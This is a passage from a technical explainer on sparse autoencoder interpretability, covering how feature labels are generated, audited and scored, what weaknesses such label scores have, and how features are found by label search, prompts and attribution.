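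The pipeline may produce no label for a feature if the corpus lacks text that activates it. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features never fired in Neuronpedia's data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these "dead" features from Gemma 2 2B and tried to activate them. They used each feature's decoder direction to work out which tokens it promoted or suppressed, then built 1,600 prompts per feature from those tokens and from descriptions based on them. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the residual stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, a two-token prompt was enough, made up of the beginning-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are unusual, so some of these features may still do nothing in ordinary use. But the result shows that a feature can appear dead just because the corpus was too small or too narrow.

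A user with a specialised task can run the pipeline on text suited to that task. The study of language-specific features ran it on a corpus in 15 languages, which would contain strong examples that a mostly English corpus lacks.

### Descriptions based on output

Even a perfect description of the texts on which a feature fires may give no information about how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore describe features by their effects on the output, and compare two methods for doing so.

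VocabProj uses the promoted and suppressed tokens that already appear on Neuronpedia's dashboards. For a feature with decoder direction dᵢ, it computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(dᵢ)

where W_U is the model's output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The explainer gets the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common.

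TokenChange measures a feature's effect by running the model on 32 random passages, first normally and then with the feature clamped to a high value, and averaging the change in each token's score. The explainer gets the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers.

The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of feature 5635 in an MLP dictionary at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", which suggests that it represents events, but the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year", which suggests units of time. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it helps the model to continue "election" with "year". Someone who steered with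 this feature to get more text about elections might get more text about dates.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of thousands of SAE features and neurons from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they steered the model with the described feature and with two random features, and a judge model used the description to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

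Labels written from strongly activating examples usually did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Giving the explainer all the evidence at once generally worked best on both. For Gemma 2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6–10%. For all the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B, the output-based methods also needed roughly 140 to 400 times less computation than running the model on even Neuronpedia's small corpus.

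The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years, and in another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Reading only the usual label would therefore leave something out for the 59% of features whose descriptions weren't similar.

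Output-based descriptions depend on the model's vocabulary, so they suit a feature for birds better than one for a token's position in the text. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, where many layers separate the decoder direction from the output. Neuronpedia's newer formats, which include the most promoted tokens, give the explainer a little of both input and output evidence. In its post introducing one of these formats, Neuronpedia still warned that automatic labels often describe features inaccurately.

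### An audit of 200 features

In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues checked how often feature labels on Neuronpedia are wrong. They drew 200 features at random from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for layer 31 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model (width 256K, medium L0). They then read the examples that activated each feature most strongly and compared them with its label.

| Finding | Features | Share |
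|---|---|---|
| No sufficiently coherent pattern in the strongest examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

Most of the explainer's failures were due to examples with no pattern that a person could see either. Even when there was a clear pattern, the label was wrong about half the time.

Good labels are a small minority in this dictionary. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 8% and 17% of its features have both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The share of coherent features that have accurate labels is much less certain because the sample contained only 45 coherent features. It could be from about 37% to 65%.

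Manual judgement adds uncertainty that these ranges don't include. Meng and colleagues don't report how many people judged the features or how often they agreed, and people could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently coherent". A reader can also miss a real pattern, such as one in a language they don't know or one that shows only in the feature's effect on the output. The audit therefore shows that people couldn't interpret 77.5% of the features from the evidence the explainer usually gets, not that those features are meaningless.

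Applying the 11.5% to other dictionaries would also be a mistake. Meng and colleagues later used a language model to filter labels from twelve Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, all of the same width, and kept only those that were specific and matched nearly all the examples. The sizes of the sets they could fill imply that roughly 5–10% of features passed at layer 31 of the 27B model, which is close to the hand audit's result, and at least 19% passed at layer 16. In all three models they filtered, the layer about halfway through, which is layer 31 in the 27B model, supplied the fewest good labels. He, Zhao and colleagues also found a dip near the middle of two Gemma 2 models with a different labelling method. The audit may therefore have sampled a layer with unusually poor labels.

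Good labels were more common among low-numbered features, which fits the Matryoshka training of Gemma Scope 2. Only about one in 16 features in a random sample from the 262,144 has a number below 16,384, so a user who starts with the lowest numbers should find good labels more often than the audit did.

Labels pass easier tests more often. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied their input test to Neuronpedia labels for 1,080 features from three older models, 46% passed. A label passes this test if sentences that fit it activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do, so even a label that is far too broad can pass. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text of the labels did better than chance at sorting features into three narrative categories based on the features' activations. Labels can be useful for narrowing down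 a large set of features even when any one label is likely to be wrong.

### Reading the decoder direction

Meng and colleagues did the audit because they needed good labels to train on. Their method, SAEVerbalizer, adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to describe the feature's meaning. It does not use the corpus.

The model gets a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, SAEVerbalizer changes the activation h of each of the prompt's last four tokens to

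h′ = h + α n̄ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

where n̄ is the average length of those four activations and α is 0.2. This is steering, with the strength set relative to the size of the activations. The layers up to the injection point stay frozen, and training adjusts the later ones until the model's answer matches the feature's label. The training labels are the Neuronpedia labels that passed the filter.

A judge model checked whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia one, on features that the verbalizer hadn't seen in training. With 48,000 training labels at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52.3% of features with good labels, 56.1% of those that met a stricter standard, and 80.5% of low-numbered features that met the stricter standard. Before training, the same model scored at most 2.5% on any of the three sets, and 1,500 training labels were enough to reach 36–74%.

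Agreement depends heavily on the model and layer. At layer 31 of the 27B model, the layer used in the audit, it was about 39% on the two sets drawn from the whole dictionary. At layer 22 of the 1B model, it never exceeded 7%. Meng and colleagues suggest that injecting a direction late leaves the model too few layers to process it.

A label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. The judge was also lenient, counting a label as agreeing if it was broader or narrower than the reference, or directly associated with it. A disagreement could mean that the new label was better. One feature's strongest token was always "forever", which was exactly the verbalizer's label, while Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The more serious limit is that the scores cover only features whose strongest examples already had a clear pattern, so they don't measure whether SAEVerbalizer can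 explain the kind of feature that made up 77.5% of the audit.

The main advantage of a trained verbalizer is that it can label many features without example texts. The verbalizer from layer 16 also worked without more training on a second, 64K-wide dictionary at the same layer, where it agreed with 64–66% of the references drawn from the whole dictionary. This could save a lot of repeated work for a suite with several dictionaries per layer.

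### Training the explainer on activations

SAEExplainer also injects the decoder direction into a language model. It first trains the model on Neuronpedia labels, then corrects it according to whether the labels it writes work.

For each of several thousand new features, the explainer writes six candidate labels. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the original model and SAE. Each score is the feature's highest activation across the candidate's four texts. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible candidate with a clearly lower score becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer on these pairs to make it more likely to write labels like the preferred ones. The researchers repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

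Feature 9386 of a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary shows the effect. After the initial training, its label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written to fit that label activated the feature strongly. After the second round, the label referred to shipbuilding and the commissioning of Royal Navy ships, including cancellations, and all of the sentences written to fit it activated the feature strongly.

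He, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 300 unseen features per layer. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activated the feature to more than half its highest recorded level. For the last column, three people each used the labels of 50 features to pick which of two similar texts activated the feature. Guessing would average 25 correct answers out of 50.

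| Source of label | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default, GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 33.9 | 16.2 | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

SAEExplainer did best in every column, but on the first two models most of the improvement over the default labels came from using a stronger explainer. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, switching from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 19 points, and SAEExplainer added another six. For someone who cares about a dozen features, asking a strong model for new labels is much less work than training an explainer. SAEExplainer's advantage over the stronger models was larger on Gemma 2 27B, where they hardly helped, but even its labels failed for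 most sentences.

The sentence test may favour SAEExplainer because it resembles the training reward, though the researchers used different prompts for training and testing to limit this. The human test doesn't have this problem, and in it SAEExplainer led Claude by six percentage points, about the same as at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

The reward depends only on how strongly the texts activate the feature. A label that names one trigger word can earn a high score even if the feature also fires on many other things, so the training may replace labels that are too broad with ones that are too narrow. He, Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they increased the number of candidates from two to ten. A larger share of sentences activated the feature, but the score on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test fell steadily. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, SAEExplainer's labels passed that test only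 38% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5's and not far above the one-third expected from guessing. Its labels are therefore more useful for building a detector than for choosing a feature to steer with.

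## What label scores measure

Checking labels by hand is too slow for a whole dictionary, so developers usually have a language model do it. This model, the scorer, gets a feature's label and some new text, and predicts where the feature fires. Better predictions give a higher label score. Researchers also average these scores to compare dictionaries or architectures. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that the neurons of a sparse model score 43% higher than those of a dense model with the same prediction loss, based on 100 neurons with 20 test texts each.

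### Four ways to score a label

The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023 to test descriptions of neurons. The scorer predicts the activation at every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions pₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens in the test, and ā and p̄ are averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of the test with ten 64-token fragments, five on which the feature fires strongly and five chosen at random.

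Predicting every token is expensive. In 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model. Much of the later work uses two cheaper tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and picks out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. One formula works for both:

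balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

Suppose a test has 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones, and the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 but rejects only two of the five. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.65. Its plain accuracy is higher, at 20 out of 25, or 80%, but a scorer that accepted every example would also get 80%. That scorer's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

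Papers report these tests with different metrics. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) follows the SAEBench benchmark and defines the score as accuracy, the share of correct answers. Others use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random activating example gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. If the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which is the same as accuracy when the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples.

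Paulo and colleagues recommend using both detection and fuzzing to catch labels that describe the tokens but not the context. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". The label can score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It scores worse on detection if the test includes texts about money that contain "bank", because the scorer accepts those too.

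Purity, from *FADE* (2025), starts from texts that fit the label and asks whether they are the ones that activate the feature most. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains, the scorer rates how well each text fits the label as 0, 1 or 2, and the test discards the doubtful 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

AP = (1/P) × Σ (precision at rank k), summed over the ranks k of texts that fit the label

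Here P is the number of fitting texts, and the precision at rank k is the share of the top k texts that fit. If four texts, ordered from the strongest activation to the weakest, have ratings of 2, 0, 2 and 0, the precision is 1 at the first fitting text and ⅔ at the second, so the purity is 0.83. For a large test, the chance level is about the share of texts that fit, so whether a purity of 0.6 is good depends on the test set.

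### Repeating the test

A score is of little use for choosing features if repeating the test changes which features come out on top. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to about 270 features per experiment. They varied four things, one at a time:

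- the random draw of ten examples from the 100 texts that activate the feature most (five draws)
- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

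An ICC of 1 means a feature gets the same score every time. An ICC near 0 means two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Estimates can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
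|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect except on fuzzing scores, but drawing new examples made all four metrics unreliable. Changing the corpus also made them unreliable, although some of that variation may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language should behave differently on GitHub code. Reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, where that explanation is less convincing because both are general collections. By comparison, switching between three SAE architectures accounted for at most 15% of the variance in any metric.

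The effect on choosing features is easier to see from the top ten. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. They divided the Jaccard overlap (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the result was 0.82, slightly worse than chance. For detection it was 2.09, which corresponds to about 0.9 shared features, compared with an average of 0.4 for two random lists of ten from 239 features. Fuzzing did best, with about two of the ten features shared. When only the wording of the label changed, the top ten for detection had about nine features in common.

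The average detection score doesn't reveal this problem. It stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia-160M because errors in individual scores cancel out over more than 200 features. The features' scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. With ten activating and ten non-activating texts, one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05, enough to move it past many others. The low ICC for detection therefore means only that 20 texts are too few to distinguish these features, not that their scores vary widely between draws.

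Simulation scores varied widely between draws, and their average on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Differences in the labels did not cause this variation. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, and the detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Getting the same label on every run therefore doesn't show that its score is reliable.

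Some of the instability in simulation may be specific to this experiment. The average scores for the five draws followed almost the same pattern on both models: 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. Independent samples would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the draws probably had something in common across features, such as a random seed. The simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print also asks for one number per text instead of one per token. The top-ten comparison is better evidence of instability than the ICC, because a shift that affects all features equally doesn't change their order.

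The study covers one scorer and one layer per model, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Its remedy is to repeat the scoring with several random draws and not to rely on a ranking if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

### Scoring without the label

Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined whether a simple rule could pass the tests without using the label or the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 dictionary. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

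The rule works because of how the code places the marks. In an activating example, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that example. A non-activating example has no activations, so the code marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with nonzero activation in the activating examples, rounded up. Suppose a feature's activations in a typical passage are 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero elsewhere. Only the first token passes the cutoff of 3, so the passage gets one mark, while a non-activating passage gets three. Anyone who noticed this difference could answer every question correctly without knowing what the feature was about.

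In the stored runs, non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9. The rule accepts any example whose number of marks differs from n, so it requires n as an input. A second rule uses only the marks in the run. It accepts every example with fewer marks than the run's maximum, and it scored 0.905. Chen then tested this second rule, fixed in advance, on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On only 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n again scored higher, but the result for the second rule was inconclusive. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the original code, which also reproduced the stored order of the examples.

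Other tests have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak at the ninth token. A "simulator" that always predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.73. A newer version of the fuzzing code no longer centres the examples by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating example. A rule based on that position scores 0.978. SAEBench's detection test uses unmarked text, so counting marks can't raise the score.

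These results show only that a scorer could do well without the label. To test whether scorers do, Chen removed the cue by giving the non-activating examples the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two stored scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently not been counting marks. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available to rerun. In the stored runs, it accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when the centre token was unmarked, which could mean that it used the position of the marks or that those examples were harder.

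For simulation, cutting the text at random positions removes the position cue, because the peak can then be anywhere. Chen did this for 49 features and also gave the scorer another feature's label. A commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B had correlations of 0.194 and 0.019. So the scores depend on the label when the position cue is removed, but they are much lower than 0.73.

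Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if

score with the real label > best score of any label-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled label

The rules in the middle have to be chosen in advance and run on the same examples. Repeating the test, as van der Ben and colleagues recommend, wouldn't catch this kind of problem, because a cue present in every run doesn't make the scores vary.

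Chen does not show that any published ranking of features or dictionaries is wrong. Jev's scores on the centred examples and on the randomly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance found no sign that the cue had reordered the features. But the test was weak. When Chen planted a cue in half of 43 features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts. The safest reading is that the *level* of these fuzzing scores means little and that the cue's effect on rankings is unknown.

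### Features of an untrained model

A score that is repeatable and depends on the label may still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and replaced everything else. They also used the original models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, with new noise each time a token appeared.

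They then labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

A random model's features can have good labels even though the model can't have learned what a legal contract is. The text it receives is already made of sparse parts, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values for what is present and D holds the direction for each item. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks can preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it, though they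 leave open which effect matters in real models.

Critics replied that the scores were similar because the test was too easy. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that SAEs on random models still find features for single tokens. A label such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and score. Another commenter expected the features of random models to be much worse than those of real ones, and blamed the evaluation method. The discussion also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who had tried random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features, and others they couldn't interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code. In their one-layer model, label scores did differ between trained and random weights.

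Heap and colleagues' measurements support the critics' explanation. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. The two sides therefore disagree less about the result than about how surprising it should be. Someone choosing features can learn very little from a perfect score for "the word 'file'", since an SAE could find such a feature in a model that had never been trained.

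### Features with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one of three restrictions:

- A frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
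- A frozen encoder keeps the random encoder directions, so training can change only each feature's threshold and decoder direction.

Detection scores averaged 0.87 for the soft-frozen dictionaries and 0.90 for normal ones. The scores cover 200 features from each dictionary, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature.

This result is less damaging than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a soft-frozen direction can still change substantially during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Second, and more basically, labels describe where a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained without restriction in both decoder tests.

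The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant comparison for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. At least two thirds of the normal features scored 0.7 or more, because their average was 0.90 and no score can exceed 1. A score above 0.7 is thus only about two to three times as common among normal features as among those with random encoder directions. Detection scores can distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones on average, but not with much confidence for a single feature.

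Random features can score well because a high threshold selects the few texts that lie furthest in some direction, and such texts often have something in common. Choosing the best of many features makes a high score more likely, because some will match a concept by luck. In another test, Korznikov and colleagues picked, from 73,728 features, the one that best separated labelled examples of a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70 for both the normal dictionary and the frozen-decoder one, and 0.65 for the frozen-encoder one. In a test of editing facts by changing feature activations, the soft-frozen dictionary did as well as the normal one (0.73 against 0.72), while the fully frozen decoder did worse, at 0.57 to 0.62. They call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

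### Interpreting one feature's score

A high detection score is evidence that a feature's label fits the texts on which the feature fires better than it fits random texts. Larger tests give stronger evidence. If the scorer gets 18 of 20 texts right, its accuracy on a much larger set of similar texts could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With 90 of 100 right, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. A feature that scores 0.90 on a small test is therefore not clearly better than one that scores 0.80, which is a reason to keep both on a shortlist.

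A label can also score high when the feature fires on few of the texts that fit it. Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of activating texts as fitting the label and rejects 90% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9, and the feature fires in one text out of 1,000. In a collection of 100,000 texts, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and 9,990 of those that don't. The feature would fire on fewer than 1% of the accepted texts.

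The cause is often a label that is too broad, like the Dart feature's label about web development. Most random texts aren't code, so even that label would probably separate them from Dart programs quite well. Using programs in other languages as the non-activating examples would be a much harder test, and it takes little work for a shortlist of a dozen features. Scoring each feature again with another feature's label takes just as little work and shows how much of the score comes from the label.

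A label can score low because it is wrong or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe, as was the case for most features in Meng and colleagues' audit. None of the four tests measures the feature's effect on the model's output. *FADE* measures that separately with a steering test called faithfulness.

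## Finding features by searching labels and trying prompts

A label describes the concept a feature represents, but someone with a task starts with a concept and has to find the features that represent it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, treats this as a separate problem in work on image models. A user who has labelled examples can select features statistically. Otherwise, the user can search the labels for the concept, or write a text that contains it and see which features activate.

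### Searching the labels

Keyword search returns the features whose labels contain a chosen word, so the results depend on how the explainer phrased each label. On Neuronpedia, the labels for one Gemma 2 feature include "terms related to searching and seeking out information or objects" and "search for". The word "seeking" matches only the first, and "look for" matches neither.

Embedding search depends less on exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and each label's vector eᵢ,

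similarity = q · eᵢ / (‖q‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

and lists the labels from most to least similar. A query such as "looking for something" should then find this feature under either label.

A keyword search returns nothing if no label contains the keyword. An embedding search always returns the nearest labels, even when the dictionary has nothing relevant, so getting results doesn't mean the feature exists. Neither method can find a feature that has no label.

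### Searching with a prompt

Prompt search works without labels. The user runs a text through the model and the SAE, then lists the features by how strongly they activated. *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* shows an early version of the Neuronpedia tool that searched about 300,000 GPT-2 features this way. Neuronpedia's documentation gives the example of a sentence about *Great Expectations* that also mentions London, wealth and personal growth. Any of these topics could activate features, so the tool lets users sort by activation on one chosen token.

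*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer version that lists the top features for each token separately. It searches only one dictionary at a time. Users can hide the beginning-of-text token, whose activations are often large enough to obscure the rest. They can also hide features that fire very often, but this can remove the right one. When Lin looked for a feature for words starting with "z", he allowed more frequent features than usual, because a feature for all such words should fire more often than one for "zebra". The candidate he found fired on all 427 Scrabble words starting with "z" that he tested. The test shows that the feature rarely misses such words, but not whether it also fires on words that start with other letters.

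Templeton and colleagues used prompts as their main way of finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", these five features in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on "Bridge":

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages
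5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five fit the prompt, and which one is relevant depends on the task. A filter for mentions of this bridge needs the first, while a travel site that tags landmarks would do better with the fifth. The labels make the choice quick, and Templeton and colleagues compare them to helpful variable names in a program. They also checked the first feature without using its label, by running the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several other languages. In every example, the first feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

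Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts, sometimes written by Claude, and kept only the features that fired on every prompt in a set, to remove features for syntax, punctuation and other details of individual prompts. They often also dropped features that fired on negative prompts. In one search they asked the model about itself with questions such as "How do you feel?", with a question about the weather as the negative prompt. The twelve features they list include ones for robots, ghosts and souls, and AI that threatens humanity. Three others concern first-person words, quotation marks and negation, so one negative prompt didn't remove every irrelevant feature.

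Requiring a feature to fire on every prompt can also remove relevant features. If a relevant feature fires on 80% of suitable texts, and its misses are independent, it has only a 41% chance of firing on all four prompts (0.8⁴). Adding prompts removes more noise but also more relevant features. With enough examples, users can avoid this requirement by ranking features by how they fire on each set. Templeton and colleagues did something similar in one case, fitting a linear classifier to feature activations on secure and vulnerable code.

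*Scaling Monosemanticity* also searched for features by comparing their decoder directions. Features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity tend to have related meanings, so one good feature can lead to others. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. This method is useful when a concept has split into several narrower features. For example, a single "San Francisco" feature in the paper's smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest.

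Their last method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's next token. The user picks two possible next tokens, A and B, and computes

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(h) × dᵢ · ∇ₕ(score of A − score of B)

Here ∇ₕ is the gradient, which describes how the difference between the two scores responds to a small change in the activation h. The formula estimates how much feature i contributes to the model's preference for A over B. Computing the gradient once gives estimates for all the features, whereas switching them off one by one needs a separate run for each.

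Ranking features by attribution can give very different results from ranking them by activation. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the answers "Sacramento" and "Albany". Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect when switched off, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. The ten features with the largest effect included eight of the top ten by attribution but only three of the top ten by activation. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts attribution mostly found features of the input or output. Attribution also needs a task that comes down to a choice between two tokens, so it does not suit a task like "write more formally".

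Prompt search can find features that nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and its answer was that it had, although it can't. One of the features active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation changed the answer to one that included the word and said that the model can't forget.

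Sometimes a dictionary has no feature for a concept the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They searched by prompting the model with names and having a person judge the labels of the five strongest features. For concepts with one-word names, such as chemical elements and animals, a dictionary was more likely to have a feature if the word was common in text similar to the training data. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept, especially a rare one. The model may represent it through a combination of broader features.

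### ConceptViz

Li and colleagues built ConceptViz to combine label search with checks on what a feature does. They tested it on the 26 residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer, with 16,384 features each. A search takes five steps.

1. The user types a concept, and an embedding model turns it and all the labels into vectors of 3,072 numbers. A chart shows how similar the best 2,000 labels are to the query, and GPT-4o suggests clearer wordings.
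2. The system ranks the dictionaries by how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each one supplies, then averages the three ranks.
3. The user picks a dictionary and sees its features on a map, where features with similar labels are close together.
4. For a chosen feature, the system compares how strongly sample passages activate it with how closely they match its label. A strong activation on a poorly matching passage suggests that the label leaves something out. A weak activation on a closely matching passage suggests that it is too broad.
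5. The user tests the feature on new text, then steers the model with it and compares the outputs at different strengths.

The wording of a label search matters most for ambiguous words. "Interest" can mean a financial rate, a hobby or attention, so a search for that word alone may return features for all three. Adding context, as in "interest charged on loans", should move features for the intended meaning to the top of the results.

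The averaging in the second step favours dictionaries with many related labels, which may not be what the user needs. Suppose three dictionaries supply most of the best matches:

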